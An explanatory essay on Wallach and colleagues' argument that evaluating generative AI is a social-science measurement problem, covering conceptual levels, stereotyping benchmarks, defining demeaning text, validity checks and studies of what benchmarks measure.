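# Evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem: the position of Wallach and colleagues

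## The position and the measurement theory it borrows

Generative AI systems are models that produce text, images or other content, together with the software built around them. Developers and their critics judge these systems largely through evaluations, in which they give a system tasks, score its outputs, and treat the score as a sign of a quality such as reasoning skill or bias. The most common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating a generative AI system is the same kind of task as measuring democracy or political ideology. Social scientists have worked on such problems for over fifty years, and the group argues that machine-learning researchers should take a similar approach. Seventeen of the group's twenty researchers are at Microsoft Research, and the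 others are at the University of Michigan and Stanford.

In their published abstract, Wallach and colleagues write that the measurement tasks involved in evaluating generative AI "lack sufficient scientific rigor". They describe the result with a journalist's phrase, "a tangle of sloppy tests [and] apples-to-oranges comparisons". In an earlier wording of the abstract, they called the tasks only "especially difficult".

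Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluators want to measure abstract concepts, such as reasoning, stereotyping and harm, which nobody can observe directly and which evaluators have to infer from something else. People also disagree about what these words mean, across cultures and languages and even within a single use of a system. Like democracy and ideology, the concepts are bound up with people and society. There is therefore no agreed true score to check a test against. A tester can compare the output of a program that reads handwritten digits with the digits people wrote, but has no such answer key for "demeaning text". Wallach and colleagues add that when researchers do share a set of labels, its popularity does not show that anyone has validated it.

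### Four levels between an idea and a number

The framework comes from political science. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) sought a standard that quantitative and qualitative scholars could share when they argue over whether a score captures the idea behind it. They separated four levels, described below using Wallach and colleagues' names for them and the example of physical fitness.

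- The **background concept** is the whole range of meanings people attach to a term. For fitness this takes in stamina, strength, a healthy weight and quick recovery from illness.
- The **systematized concept** is one explicit definition from that range, tied to something observable: fitness as the capacity to sustain hard effort, which shows in how far a person can run in a fixed time.
- The **measurement instrument** is the procedure that yields a number, here a twelve-minute run on a marked track with a rule for counting unfinished laps.
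- The **measurement** is the result for a particular case, say 2,400 metres.

The separation distinguishes disputes about the definition from disputes about the instrument. Someone who objects that the run ignores strength is disputing the definition, and a better stopwatch will not resolve the objection. Wallach and colleagues call this a conceptual debate. They call it an operational debate when the critic accepts the definition but disputes the instrument, for example because the track is ten metres short. Adcock and Collier illustrate the distinction with Mexico before 2000, the year its long-dominant party lost the presidency and handed over power. Suppose an index gives Mexico in that period 5 out of 10 for democracy and a critic thinks the score is wrong. To settle the question, we need to know whether the critic thinks the index misapplies its own definition or that the definition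 leaves out something democracy requires.

Adcock and Collier think only some concepts need this much care. Concepts range from "triangle", which has one definition that nearly everybody accepts, to "democracy", for which a scholar has to choose a definition. If the chosen definition is too far from ordinary usage, it will be misunderstood. The scholar should also go beyond a one-sentence definition and set out the concept's parts and how it relates to neighbouring concepts. That last requirement is directly relevant to the AI benchmarks discussed below.

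### From fairness to generative AI

This group's use of measurement theory in AI grew out of work on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019; conference version 2021), Jacobs and Wallach argued that computer scientists tend to treat an abstract quantity and their chosen stand-in for it as the same thing, and that many of the harms discussed in the fairness literature result from a mismatch between the two. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra medical support. The support is meant for patients with the greatest care needs, but many of the models predict care costs. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed, and in one model only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. Such a model can predict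 costs well and still select the wrong patients. Another example is a risk score used in American courts, whose developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition counts false arrests and misses crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

Jacobs and Wallach then applied the same reasoning to fairness. In their view, researchers who disagreed over mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm were defending different ideas of what fairness is. They saw this as a dispute about values, although researchers had treated it as technical, and thought the people most affected could hardly join it while it was conducted in equations.

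The extension to generative AI began with *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, November 2024), a workshop paper that set out the thesis in brief. The full version, with some substantive changes, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025.

| | Adcock and Collier, 2001 | Wallach and colleagues, 2024 | Wallach and colleagues, 2025 |
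|---|---|---|---|
| Object of measurement | Political concepts such as democracy | Capabilities, impacts, opportunities and risks of AI systems | Capabilities, behaviors and impacts of AI systems |
| Processes that link the levels | Conceptualization, operationalization, scoring of cases, with revision back up the levels | Systematization, operationalization, application | The same three, plus interrogation |
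| What validity checks apply to | The fit between scores and the chosen definition | Operational debates | Operational and conceptual debates |

The change in the first row brings the object closer to what a tester can observe. In the 2024 text, a risk is a possibility, such as a privacy violation, whereas a behavior, such as repeating pieces of the training data, is something a tester can look for in the outputs. Interrogation, the new process, means gathering evidence on whether the instruments and their results are valid.

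The last row shows where Wallach and colleagues depart from Adcock and Collier. For Adcock and Collier, a dispute over the definition is worth having but lies "outside the realm of measurement validity". They exclude it for a practical reason, which is that testing a score against a concept with several competing meanings may give a different answer for each meaning. Wallach and colleagues quoted that warning with approval in 2024, but a year later they recommended using the validity checks on the definition as well. Suppose a team defines demeaning text by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a social group to animals. People with disabilities might object that the list omits a pattern they know well, being called "inspirational". On the 2025 account, this objection is evidence against the measurement's validity, and the team has to address it.

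Both positions have merit. The newer one gives outsiders a recognized way to challenge a definition. Wallach and colleagues count this among the framework's main benefits, because policymakers, users and members of marginalized communities can argue about a written definition far more easily than about a classifier. The older one prevents people from calling a measurement valid merely because it uses the definition they prefer. The two may differ little in practice, since Adcock and Collier allowed what they called friendly amendments to a definition. For example, scholars of Latin America noticed that some elected civilian governments had little authority over the military, so they added effective power to govern to their definition of democracy.

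### Benchmarks without a definition

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept to the instrument without an explicit definition in between. Their main examples are two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models.

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, define a stereotype as "an over-generalized belief about a particular group of people". They gave crowdworkers in the United States a target such as "Christian" and asked for a sentence and three words to put in it: one that fits the stereotype, one that goes against it and one that is unrelated. One example uses "conservative", "accepting" and "bananas" to complete a sentence about the writer's Christian friends. Five other workers then classified each item, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the 83 percent on which at least three agreed. The final set has 16,995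 items on gender, profession, race and religion. A model's stereotype score is the percentage of items on which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotype than to its opposite, and the ideal score is 50.

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers write a sentence that expresses or violates a stereotype about a historically disadvantaged American group, then copy it, replacing that group with an advantaged one. The set has 1,508 pairs across nine types of bias. Here too a model should score 50, and three widely used models of the time scored between 60.5 and 67.0.

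The meaning of those extra ten to seventeen points depends on what the workers took a stereotype to be. Nangia and colleagues asked their validators whether a sentence clearly shows or violates a cultural stereotype "that you recognize", which left the definition to each worker. Wallach and colleagues point out that workers may well have held contradictory definitions, for instance on whether a factually true generalization about a group counts. The two benchmarks also vary different things. StereoSet
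 keeps the group fixed and changes the attribute, while CrowS-Pairs keeps the attribute fixed and changes the group. As Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) show in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, a StereoSet-style item can reveal whether a model links mothers with "caring" more than with "mean", but not whether it links "caring" with mothers more than with fathers, which is the association that does the social damage.

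Nangia and colleagues checked the data by having new crowdworkers judge 100 items from each benchmark. The workers accepted 80 percent of the CrowS-Pairs items and 62 percent of the StereoSet items. But they answered the same question as the original workers, about stereotypes they recognized. Their votes show how far American crowdworkers share an intuition, but don't show that the items match a definition.

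Blodgett and colleagues read the items themselves. Their title comes from a StereoSet item labelled "race" in the metadata. Its opening sentence expresses a liking for Norwegian salmon, and its two candidate continuations describe an exchange student who excels either at art and drama or at football. Four of them coded random samples of 100 items and found that only 6 percent of StereoSet's single-sentence items, none of its two-sentence items and 3 percent of the CrowS-Pairs items were free of problems. Spelling mistakes counted as problems, but excluding spelling, grammar and similar lapses raises the shares only to 10, 9 and 7 percent.

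Three of the five people behind that audit, including Wallach, also co-wrote the position paper, so the diagnosis and its best evidence come partly from the same people. The maintainers of CrowS-Pairs have nonetheless accepted the finding, and their code repository now carries a notice that the dataset may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. Even so, *Addressing Stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2025) relies on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs to detect bias, and *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) describes StereoSet as foundational.

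### Is it social science?

Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection in conversation that evaluating AI is not social science, so the framework is irrelevant. They answer that people use these systems more and more widely, often for subjective, "human" tasks, so many of the concepts at issue are deeply entangled with society. They consider measuring those concepts a new type of social science.

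The answer seems plainly right for stereotyping, but less obviously right for tasks where a machine can check success. For example, a proof-checking program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. No annotator has to interpret anything, and "correct proof in this formal system" is a concept much more like "triangle" than like "democracy". If the program accepts the proof, the AI system has proved the theorem, and no social science is needed to establish that result.

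Evaluators usually want to go further and say that the system is good at mathematical reasoning, an ability that no single proof exhibits in full. Wallach and colleagues note that education researchers disagree about what mathematical reasoning is, and that benchmark designers start from different ideas of it. The designers of MATH, a set of competition-style problems, refer to problem-solving abilities, while the designers of FrontierMath, a much harder set, refer to possible contributions to mathematical research. Evaluators may also count different things, such as correct answers, correct steps or redundant steps. Correct answers can also come from something other than reasoning. In some cases, scores have risen with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning. So even when each result is certain, evaluators need to define the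 ability and check the inference from the results to it.

This supports only part of the reply. The point about abstraction applies to mathematics, but the point about society adds little there, and a sceptic could accept everything in the last paragraph while calling it ordinary measurement theory. Social questions matter more in some other cases where the check is mechanical. Software can find verbatim copying of training data without human judgement, but someone must first decide whether a match of 30 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is enough or whether it takes 50, and disputes over privacy and copyright depend on such decisions.

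Wallach and colleagues want to borrow the process of measurement from the social sciences. They explicitly warn against naively transferring instruments designed for humans, such as competency tests, to AI systems. The reason is in their source, Adcock and Collier, who stress that the same score can mean different things in different contexts. Adcock and Collier cite a five-country study of political participation, which found that party membership meant roughly the same thing in four of the countries but something else in the United States. The researchers therefore counted campaign work for the Americans instead. If a question can lose its meaning between two electorates, an exam written for people may lose much more of its meaning when given to a language model, so whoever wants to use the score has to show that it still means what it meant for people.

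## From a vague concept to a measurement

Wallach and colleagues explain their framework with a running example, measuring the extent of text that demeans social groups in the outputs of a system built on a language model. Evaluators turn this concept into a number through three processes. They define the concept explicitly (systematization), develop instruments to measure it (operationalization), and use those instruments on data (application).

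### Defining demeaning text

The evaluators begin by choosing the groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Next they choose a definition, which Wallach and colleagues take from a co-author's earlier work. It covers text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations" and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Careful readers could still disagree about whether a sentence fits this definition, so the evaluators need to specify features that a reader can identify in the text. They turn to social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology, where researchers often define such text by its linguistic patterns. These patterns include equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease, mentioning qualities that make its members sound like objects, and calling for others to treat them like animals.

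Each pattern then becomes an indicator, a variable that captures one observable feature of the concept. In this example, the indicator is the number of times the pattern occurs in an output. The evaluators must also say how to combine the indicators, and here they add them.

Suppose we score three outputs about older workers by adding up the demeaning patterns in each. The first equates them with worn-out machines once and mentions machine-like qualities twice, so it scores 3. The second contains none of the patterns and scores 0. The third equates them with an animal once and scores 1. The total for the set is 4. Because every occurrence counts equally, the first output is rated three times as demeaning as the third, even if most older workers would find the animal comparison worse. Anyone who objects to this equal weighting is disputing the definition, because the rule for combining indicators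 is part of the systematized concept.

### Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as speech acts

The few patterns above only illustrate a systematization. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), all twelve of whom also co-wrote the position paper, give a full one in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They start from the philosopher J. L. Austin's account of what people do by speaking. The question "Can you pass the salt?" has a wording, a purpose (it is a request) and effects, such as somebody passing the salt. Corvi and colleagues analyse a system's outputs in the same way, with the purpose corresponding to the system's behavior and the effects to its impacts. Many theorists define the purpose of an utterance by what the speaker intends, but the group does not think these systems have intentions, so it relies on how a human reader would take the output.

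On this account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are behaviors. The harm is their shared effect: they entrench a social hierarchy that gives some groups more power, status or opportunity than others. An annotator can find a behavior in an output, such as a demeaning sentence, but cannot tell from the output whether it had an effect, such as people later withdrawing from public debate. Corvi and colleagues suggest that evaluators would have to study human behavior over time to measure such effects.

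| Behavior | What the output does | Number of patterns | A mild example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as like each other and unlike outsiders, and treats some characteristic as the mark of a genuine member | 4 | Saying what members of a group should be like |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by presenting it as different, without making the characteristic a mark of genuine membership | 20 | Praising a group as "so brave" in adversity |
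| Erasing | Disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter socially | 12 | Asking whether two groups are basically the same |

The pattern of reducing people to a flattering trait would cover the complaint about calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

Corvi and colleagues compare their definitions with those behind FairPrism, an earlier dataset of 5,000 prompts and AI responses that annotators labelled for stereotyping and demeaning. Under FairPrism's guidelines, "Sally is terrible at math" is somewhat stereotyping. Corvi's group would not count it, because nothing in the sentence connects Sally's mathematics with her membership of a group, or even establishes that she is human. The two groups also disagree about a speaker who says he looks at women as he looks at Ferraris, admiring them but knowing he will never get one. FairPrism's researchers considered this neither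 stereotyping nor demeaning, while Corvi's group considers it both. The two sets of definitions would therefore give different counts for the same outputs, even if no annotator made a mistake. Corvi and colleagues also expect their finer patterns to make annotators agree more often, which is plausible, but they ran no annotation experiment to check it.

### Building the instrument

Once they have a definition, the evaluators can decide who will look for the patterns. Sociolinguists are practised at spotting them, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training. The evaluators then write guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and run pilot studies to find where annotators disagree and which questions still need settling, such as what counts as an animal.

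In practice, the definition and the instrument develop together. The first two decisions on Corvi and colleagues' list for writing guidelines are who will use them and how detailed the labels will be. These are operational decisions, but they influence the conceptual ones that follow. Wallach and colleagues also expect evaluators to revise the definition because of cost and feasibility. Separating the definition from the instrument is still useful because it lets a critic see whether the evaluators dropped a pattern because it was irrelevant or because it was expensive to annotate.

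Software can detect copied training data, but the result can depend heavily on whether a passage must be 30 or 50 tokens long to count, and on whether a translation counts as a near-verbatim copy. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 outputs, 10 contain a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data, and another 20 contain a copied passage of 30 to 49 tokens. A further 15 contain no copied passage of 30 tokens or more, but do contain a translation of a training passage of more than 50 tokens.

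| Shortest passage that counts | Translations excluded | Translations included |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 30 tokens | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The highest rate is four and a half times the lowest, for the same outputs. The appropriate rate depends on the purpose of the measurement. A publisher worried about copyright has reason to include translations. Someone worried about privacy might reject all four rates, since a phone number is much shorter than 30 tokens. Wallach and colleagues list further choices, including what to do when the training data is unavailable and which adversarial attacks to consider. Some researchers care about any training data that appears in any use of the system, while others care only about what an adversary could extract efficiently.

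### Amounts and populations

The annotators also need outputs to work on, and the choice of outputs determines what the final number describes. Adcock and Collier's four levels leave this step out because political scientists often start with a fixed dataset. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) add it in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, where they recast every evaluation as measuring an amount of a concept in instances from a population. They want evaluators to define the amount, concept, instances and population with equal care.

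Their main example is ChatSearch, an imaginary conversational search engine. Testers have already shown that it can produce stereotypes, and its developers want to know how often it does. The concept is stereotyping, the instances are responses, and the population is typical user interactions. The amount is prevalence, the share of responses that contain stereotypes. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, from the formula that estimates it from a sample. Even the instance needs a definition, because an annotator who sees a response with the user's query may label it differently from one who sees the response alone.

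The population matters most when the testers have been trying to provoke the system. Suppose that 2 percent of prompts in typical use invite the system to insult a group, and that it produces demeaning text in response to 10 percent of those prompts and 0.1 percent of all others. Again the numbers are invented. The prevalence in typical use is

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00298,

or about 0.3 percent. A team that writes only provocative prompts will find 10 percent, more than thirty times as much. Its figure is a fair estimate for provocative prompts and a very bad one for typical use.

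Adversarial prompts are still worth collecting. In this example, a random sample of 1,000 typical outputs would contain about three demeaning ones, too few for developers to learn much about preventing them. The estimated rate would also be rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 0.1 percent to almost 0.9 percent. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial use as the population when the aim is to develop mitigations, and typical use when the aim is to learn what an ordinary user will encounter. Evaluators can sometimes estimate the rate in typical use by reweighting adversarial results. If they know that 2 percent of real prompts are provocative, and have a separate sample of ordinary prompts, they can recover the 0.3 percent. This works only if the testers' provocations resemble those of real users.

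An unreleased system has no typical use to sample. Replaying users' conversations with an older system does not solve the problem, because what people type depends on the system's last reply. If the new system replies with a clarifying question where the old one gave an answer, the user's recorded next message may make no sense. Evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, and Wallach and colleagues warn that they must then validate the simulation too. The lack of real use to sample is a serious gap, because developers most want to know how prevalent a problem is before release.

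Chouldechova and colleagues say what evaluators have to specify, but acknowledge that they give no guidance on how to specify it, which questions are worth asking, or what decisions the answers should inform.

### Letting outsiders into the argument

A written definition is supposed to let people without technical training take part. Two studies from 2026 tried this, and each research team included at least one person who co-wrote the position paper.

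Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, wanted to measure whether AI-generated images depict culturally significant objects appropriately. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each community discussed images of two objects, such as a guide cane or a Kasavu saree, and listed what a good depiction needs. The researchers turned the discussions into rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, and an image had to meet every criterion to count as appropriate. A guide cane, for instance, must have a tip and no crooked handle, and must not look like a wooden walking stick.

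The participants contributed things that a language model did not. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write rubrics. Its rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is of no use to a blind person, though it did much better on the saree. Participants also had preferences that facts alone could not settle. Braille notetakers come with either a standard or a braille keyboard, and the blind participants wanted images to show the braille one.

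When a researcher applied the rubrics by hand, the results matched the participants' majority view for over 80 percent of the workshop images. This is weak evidence, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because they had written the rubrics from those same views. Participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images, and the researchers decided how to handle the disagreement. They left out highly contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red tape.

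Automating the rubrics also has to preserve the participants' influence. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new images, 50 for each object, and its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's on 78 to 88 percent of them. But the annotator accepted few of the images, so a judge could score well by rejecting all of them. For the mridangam, a South Indian drum, the annotator accepted only 10 percent, so rejecting every image would have produced 90 percent agreement, compared with GPT-4o's 84 percent. GPT-4o did better than that strategy only on the guide cane. A newer model might do better, but these results give no reason to trust the automated version of the rubrics.

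In the second study, *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) asked 23 outsiders in six New York workshops to criticize a finished definition, Corvi's account of erasing. Participants largely accepted it but questioned whether all exclusion counts as erasure. They thought limiting an event to women was exclusionary but became erasure only when the announcement implied that trans women are not women. They also identified forms of erasure that the definition omitted, such as failing to credit a minority's cultural contributions.

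One of their objections applies to the method of counting patterns in single outputs. Participants considered a system that gives every love story a heterosexual couple unless told otherwise. One such story is harmless, and one participant would call the pattern erasure only if the system kept making the same assumption after a hundred prompts. An annotator who reads outputs one at a time will not find that pattern. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the instance would have to be a set of outputs.

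Together the studies support a modest version of the claim: people without technical training can improve a definition and find faults that the specialists who wrote it missed. But Nguyen and colleagues' participants leaned liberal, and about half used AI professionally. When shown the finished taxonomy, they tended to say it looked reasonable. The researchers did not build an instrument, so we do not know whether the participants' input would have improved the measurements.

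### Whether the extra work is worth it

Some researchers have told Wallach and colleagues that they already think about their assumptions and do not need "this whole rigmarole". Wallach and colleagues reply that such researchers will find the framework easy to use, may discover assumptions they had not noticed, and will make their work easier for others to check. FairPrism is a good illustration because its creators, who include Wallach and five of her co-authors on the position paper, certainly think about assumptions, yet their guidelines still left annotators to judge for themselves how demeaning an output was.

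A harder objection to answer is that getting the field to adopt the framework will take a lot of work. Wallach and colleagues reply "Correct", and add that any other way of improving evaluation would too. They compare separating definition from instrument to separations that proved useful in computing. In 1964 the designers of IBM's System/360 distinguished the computer's logical structure from its physical realization. Network engineers distinguish a protocol from the software that implements it, and the logician Robert Kowalski distinguished the logic of an algorithm from the way a machine carries it out.

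The analogy is helpful up to a point. The System/360 design succeeded partly because different machines could run the same programs, and many instruments could likewise share one definition. But engineers can usually test whether a machine conforms to its specification, while deciding whether a guideline conforms to a definition of "demeaning" takes judgement. Definitions may also be harder to reuse in new places than protocols. Johnson and colleagues warn that a guide-cane rubric made with people in Tanzania might contain different criteria from the British one, and that a company would have to deal with thousands of communities. Wallach and colleagues point out that evaluators can use the framework without consulting social scientists or affected people, although they advise consulting them when the stakes are high. This makes the framework easier to adopt, but an evaluator who skips the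 consultation gives up the wider participation that was meant to be one of its main benefits.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that there is little guidance on what a systematization should contain, how detailed it should be, or how widely to involve stakeholders.

AI could reduce this work by writing the first draft of the definition. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tried two methods, both with OpenAI's o3, a model now well behind the best. In the direct method, a single prompt described the task and the required format. In the multi-agent method, one agent reviewed the literature, others played a panel of experts, and two more took turns drafting and criticizing the definition. The researchers applied both methods to hate-based rhetoric and to digital empathy, meaning the empathy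 people perceive in conversations with AI. For comparison, they rewrote a published, human-written definition of each concept in the same format.

One expert per concept spent about fifteen hours scoring the results from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for the definitions themselves.

| Concept | Attribute | Direct | Multi-agent | Published definition, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric | Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
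| | Connection to observable phenomena | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy | Clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| | Connection to observable phenomena | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI drafts score at least as well as the published definitions almost everywhere, but the comparison favors them because the human researchers had not written their definitions for this format. Agarwal and colleagues say that the published definitions' low scores are not evidence that they are worse. Most of the scores overall are poor. The AI drafts were often inconsistent. One defined its target groups by a list of protected characteristics, then omitted some of them from the categories that annotators would use. It also defined references to race and ethnicity as "references to groups by race and ethnicity". The elaborate method did not reliably produce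 a better definition than the single prompt, but it had the advantage of leaving a record of how it reached the definition, which critics can inspect.

To check how far the definitions draw the same distinctions, the researchers also labelled the same texts under two definitions at a time and tested how well one set of labels predicted the other. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than knowing how common each label is. For hate-based rhetoric, the scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. For digital empathy, the labels from the two AI drafts predicted each other with scores of 0.28 and 0.32, while no comparison with the human definition scored above 0.17. The same model wrote both drafts, so their agreement is little reason to trust them.

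Both experts were co-authors of the study. Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether the drafts lead to better annotations or save practitioners work. They recommend the drafts as starting points for people to revise, arguing that the usual alternative is no definition at all. They also caution that the simulated panel cannot replace real experts or affected communities.

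## Checking whether a measurement is valid

Evaluators have no answer key to check their measurements against, so they have to argue from evidence that a measurement reflects the concept. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence and apply each to their measure of demeaning text.

| Kind of validity | Question | Check on the demeaning-text measure | Where a failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
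| Face | Do the definition, instrument and results look reasonable? | Ask a colleague, who may notice that the patterns omit common slurs | Definition or instrument, depending on what looks wrong |
| Content | Does the definition cover the concept, and does the instrument follow the definition? | Ask members of the groups about the patterns, and ask outsiders to audit the scoring | Definition or instrument, depending on which part fails |
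| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of validated instruments for the same or a similar concept? | Compare them with the results of a classifier trained to find the same patterns | Instrument if the two share a definition, otherwise either or both |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measurements of different concepts? | Compare them with measurements of hostile or negative text | Either or both |
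| Hypothesis | Do the results support what people already know about the concept? | See whether they confirm that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints | Either or both |
| Predictive | Do the results predict related facts outside the definition? | Use each output's score to predict whether the prompt mentioned one of the groups | Either or both |
| Consequential | What happens because of the measurement and its use? | See whether a filter that uses the scores blocks people writing about their own lives | Any stage, including the use of the results |

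Content validity has three facets. Contestedness concerns whether people disagree about the concept. Substantive validity requires the definition to include all the relevant phenomena and nothing else, and the instrument to match the indicators. Structural validity concerns the rule for combining indicators. For example, a bug that leaves one pattern out of the total would be a structural fault in the instrument.

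When either the definition or the annotation procedure could be at fault, testing a second instrument with the same definition helps show which one is. Suppose we expect demeaning text to be linked to user complaints, but the annotation scores show no link. If a classifier that looks for the same patterns does find one, the annotation procedure is probably at fault. If the classifier finds no link either, the definition becomes suspect, although the expectation about complaints might also be wrong.

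No single check is strong evidence of validity on its own. Jacobs and Wallach call face validity "a 'sniff test' of sorts", which a measurement should pass before anyone runs the other checks. A measurement can also easily pass the predictive check in the table for the wrong reason. For example, a crude program that counted every mention of a group in the outputs, friendly or hostile, would predict very well whether the prompt had mentioned that group. Only other checks, such as reading the outputs it flags, would reveal this flaw.

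### How much evidence is enough

Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to check validity again in each new context, because the purpose and the population may have changed. For example, guidelines that list insulting animal comparisons in English may omit "owl", which can mean a fool in Hindi. Using the same procedure does not solve this problem because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement.

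Wallach and colleagues do not set a threshold for "sufficiently valid". They say there are "no definitive answers", and ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high. They also want every measurement published with its definition, its instruments and the checks that evaluators ran.

A universal threshold for validity would be hard to defend because an instrument can be accurate enough for one use but not for another. Suppose an instrument finds only half of all demeaning outputs, and two versions of a system have true rates of 0.6 and 0.3 percent. Developers comparing the versions will measure 0.3 and 0.15 percent and correctly choose the second. A regulator using the same instrument to enforce a limit of 0.5 percent will wrongly approve the first. Without a threshold, however, an evaluator can run only the two easiest checks and call the result validated.

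### Agreement with labelled data

Many machine-learning researchers already compare their instruments with a labelled dataset, and some have asked why that isn't enough. Wallach and colleagues reply that this comparison covers only "a single, very narrow definition of validity".

The reply is right, because agreement with labels can't reveal a fault in the labels themselves. In a set of 1,000 outputs, suppose 40 are demeaning, 10 of them because they call disabled people "inspirational". If the labellers' guidelines omit that pattern, only 30 outputs will be labelled demeaning. A classifier that reproduces every label will have perfect accuracy against those labels, but its estimate of the rate of demeaning outputs will be 3 percent instead of 4.

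*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that rating tasks, including tasks on demeaning language, often have several "correct" answers, depending on how the rater reads the instructions. A dataset with one label per item records only one of them, so an instrument can get a lower accuracy score when its labels fit a different but equally reasonable reading.

The objectors have a point about operational debates. Once people have settled the definition and checked the labels against it, comparing an instrument's results with those labels is an easy and sensitive way to find errors in the instrument. The comparison provides convergent evidence, so its value depends on the quality of the labels.

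### What benchmark papers report

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often the designers of language-model benchmarks offer such evidence. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, screening by a language model left 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445.

Of these papers, 78.2 percent define what they set out to measure. Reviewers judged 47.8 percent of the definitions to be contested, but the appendix lists slightly more contested concepts (225) than widely agreed ones (203), so "about half" is the safest reading.

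Some evidence of validity appears in 53.4 percent of the papers. This count is generous because it includes papers whose designers only argued that their tasks were realistic. Only 35.2 percent compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar concepts, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84 percent, readers can't easily tell whether one model's small lead is due to chance.

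The review by Bean and colleagues has limits. A second reviewer independently read only 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies release without peer review. Most importantly, the review covers what designers wrote about their benchmarks, so a benchmark with no validity evidence in its paper may still be a good one. Checking that requires analyzing scores from the benchmark.

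### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected those scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Eight of the eleven researchers also co-wrote the position paper, so this is the group's own attempt to apply part of its list. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks under eleven broad concepts such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose results depended heavily on output formatting, leaving 48.

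The main test uses rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Two benchmarks for the same concept should correlate strongly (convergence), and more strongly than benchmarks for different concepts (discrimination). The classical version of this test compares a new instrument with a validated one. Few benchmarks, if any, have been validated this way, so Desai and colleagues compared whole groups of benchmarks instead.

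Safety benchmarks for the same concept often failed to converge. Within refusal, bias and safety detection, many correlations between benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Capability benchmarks converged but, except for summarization, mostly failed to discriminate between different capabilities. A reasoning benchmark often correlated as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

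A second test used the answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers predicted held-out answers twice, once with a single ability score per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate score for each benchmark. The table shows how much the separate scores improved prediction, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
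|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept, all capabilities | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept, all safety concepts | 0.032 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helps no more than separating one reasoning benchmark from another. The last row is harder to interpret. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model rejects harmless requests, and models that do well on refusal benchmarks tend to do badly on over-refusal ones. Desai and colleagues count this inverse pattern as successful discrimination, but a single trait, a general readiness to refuse, would also produce it, and they disregard the sign of a correlation when they test individual benchmarks.

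The way a benchmark is built also affected the rankings. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed better than scores for gender bias from different benchmarks. Across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

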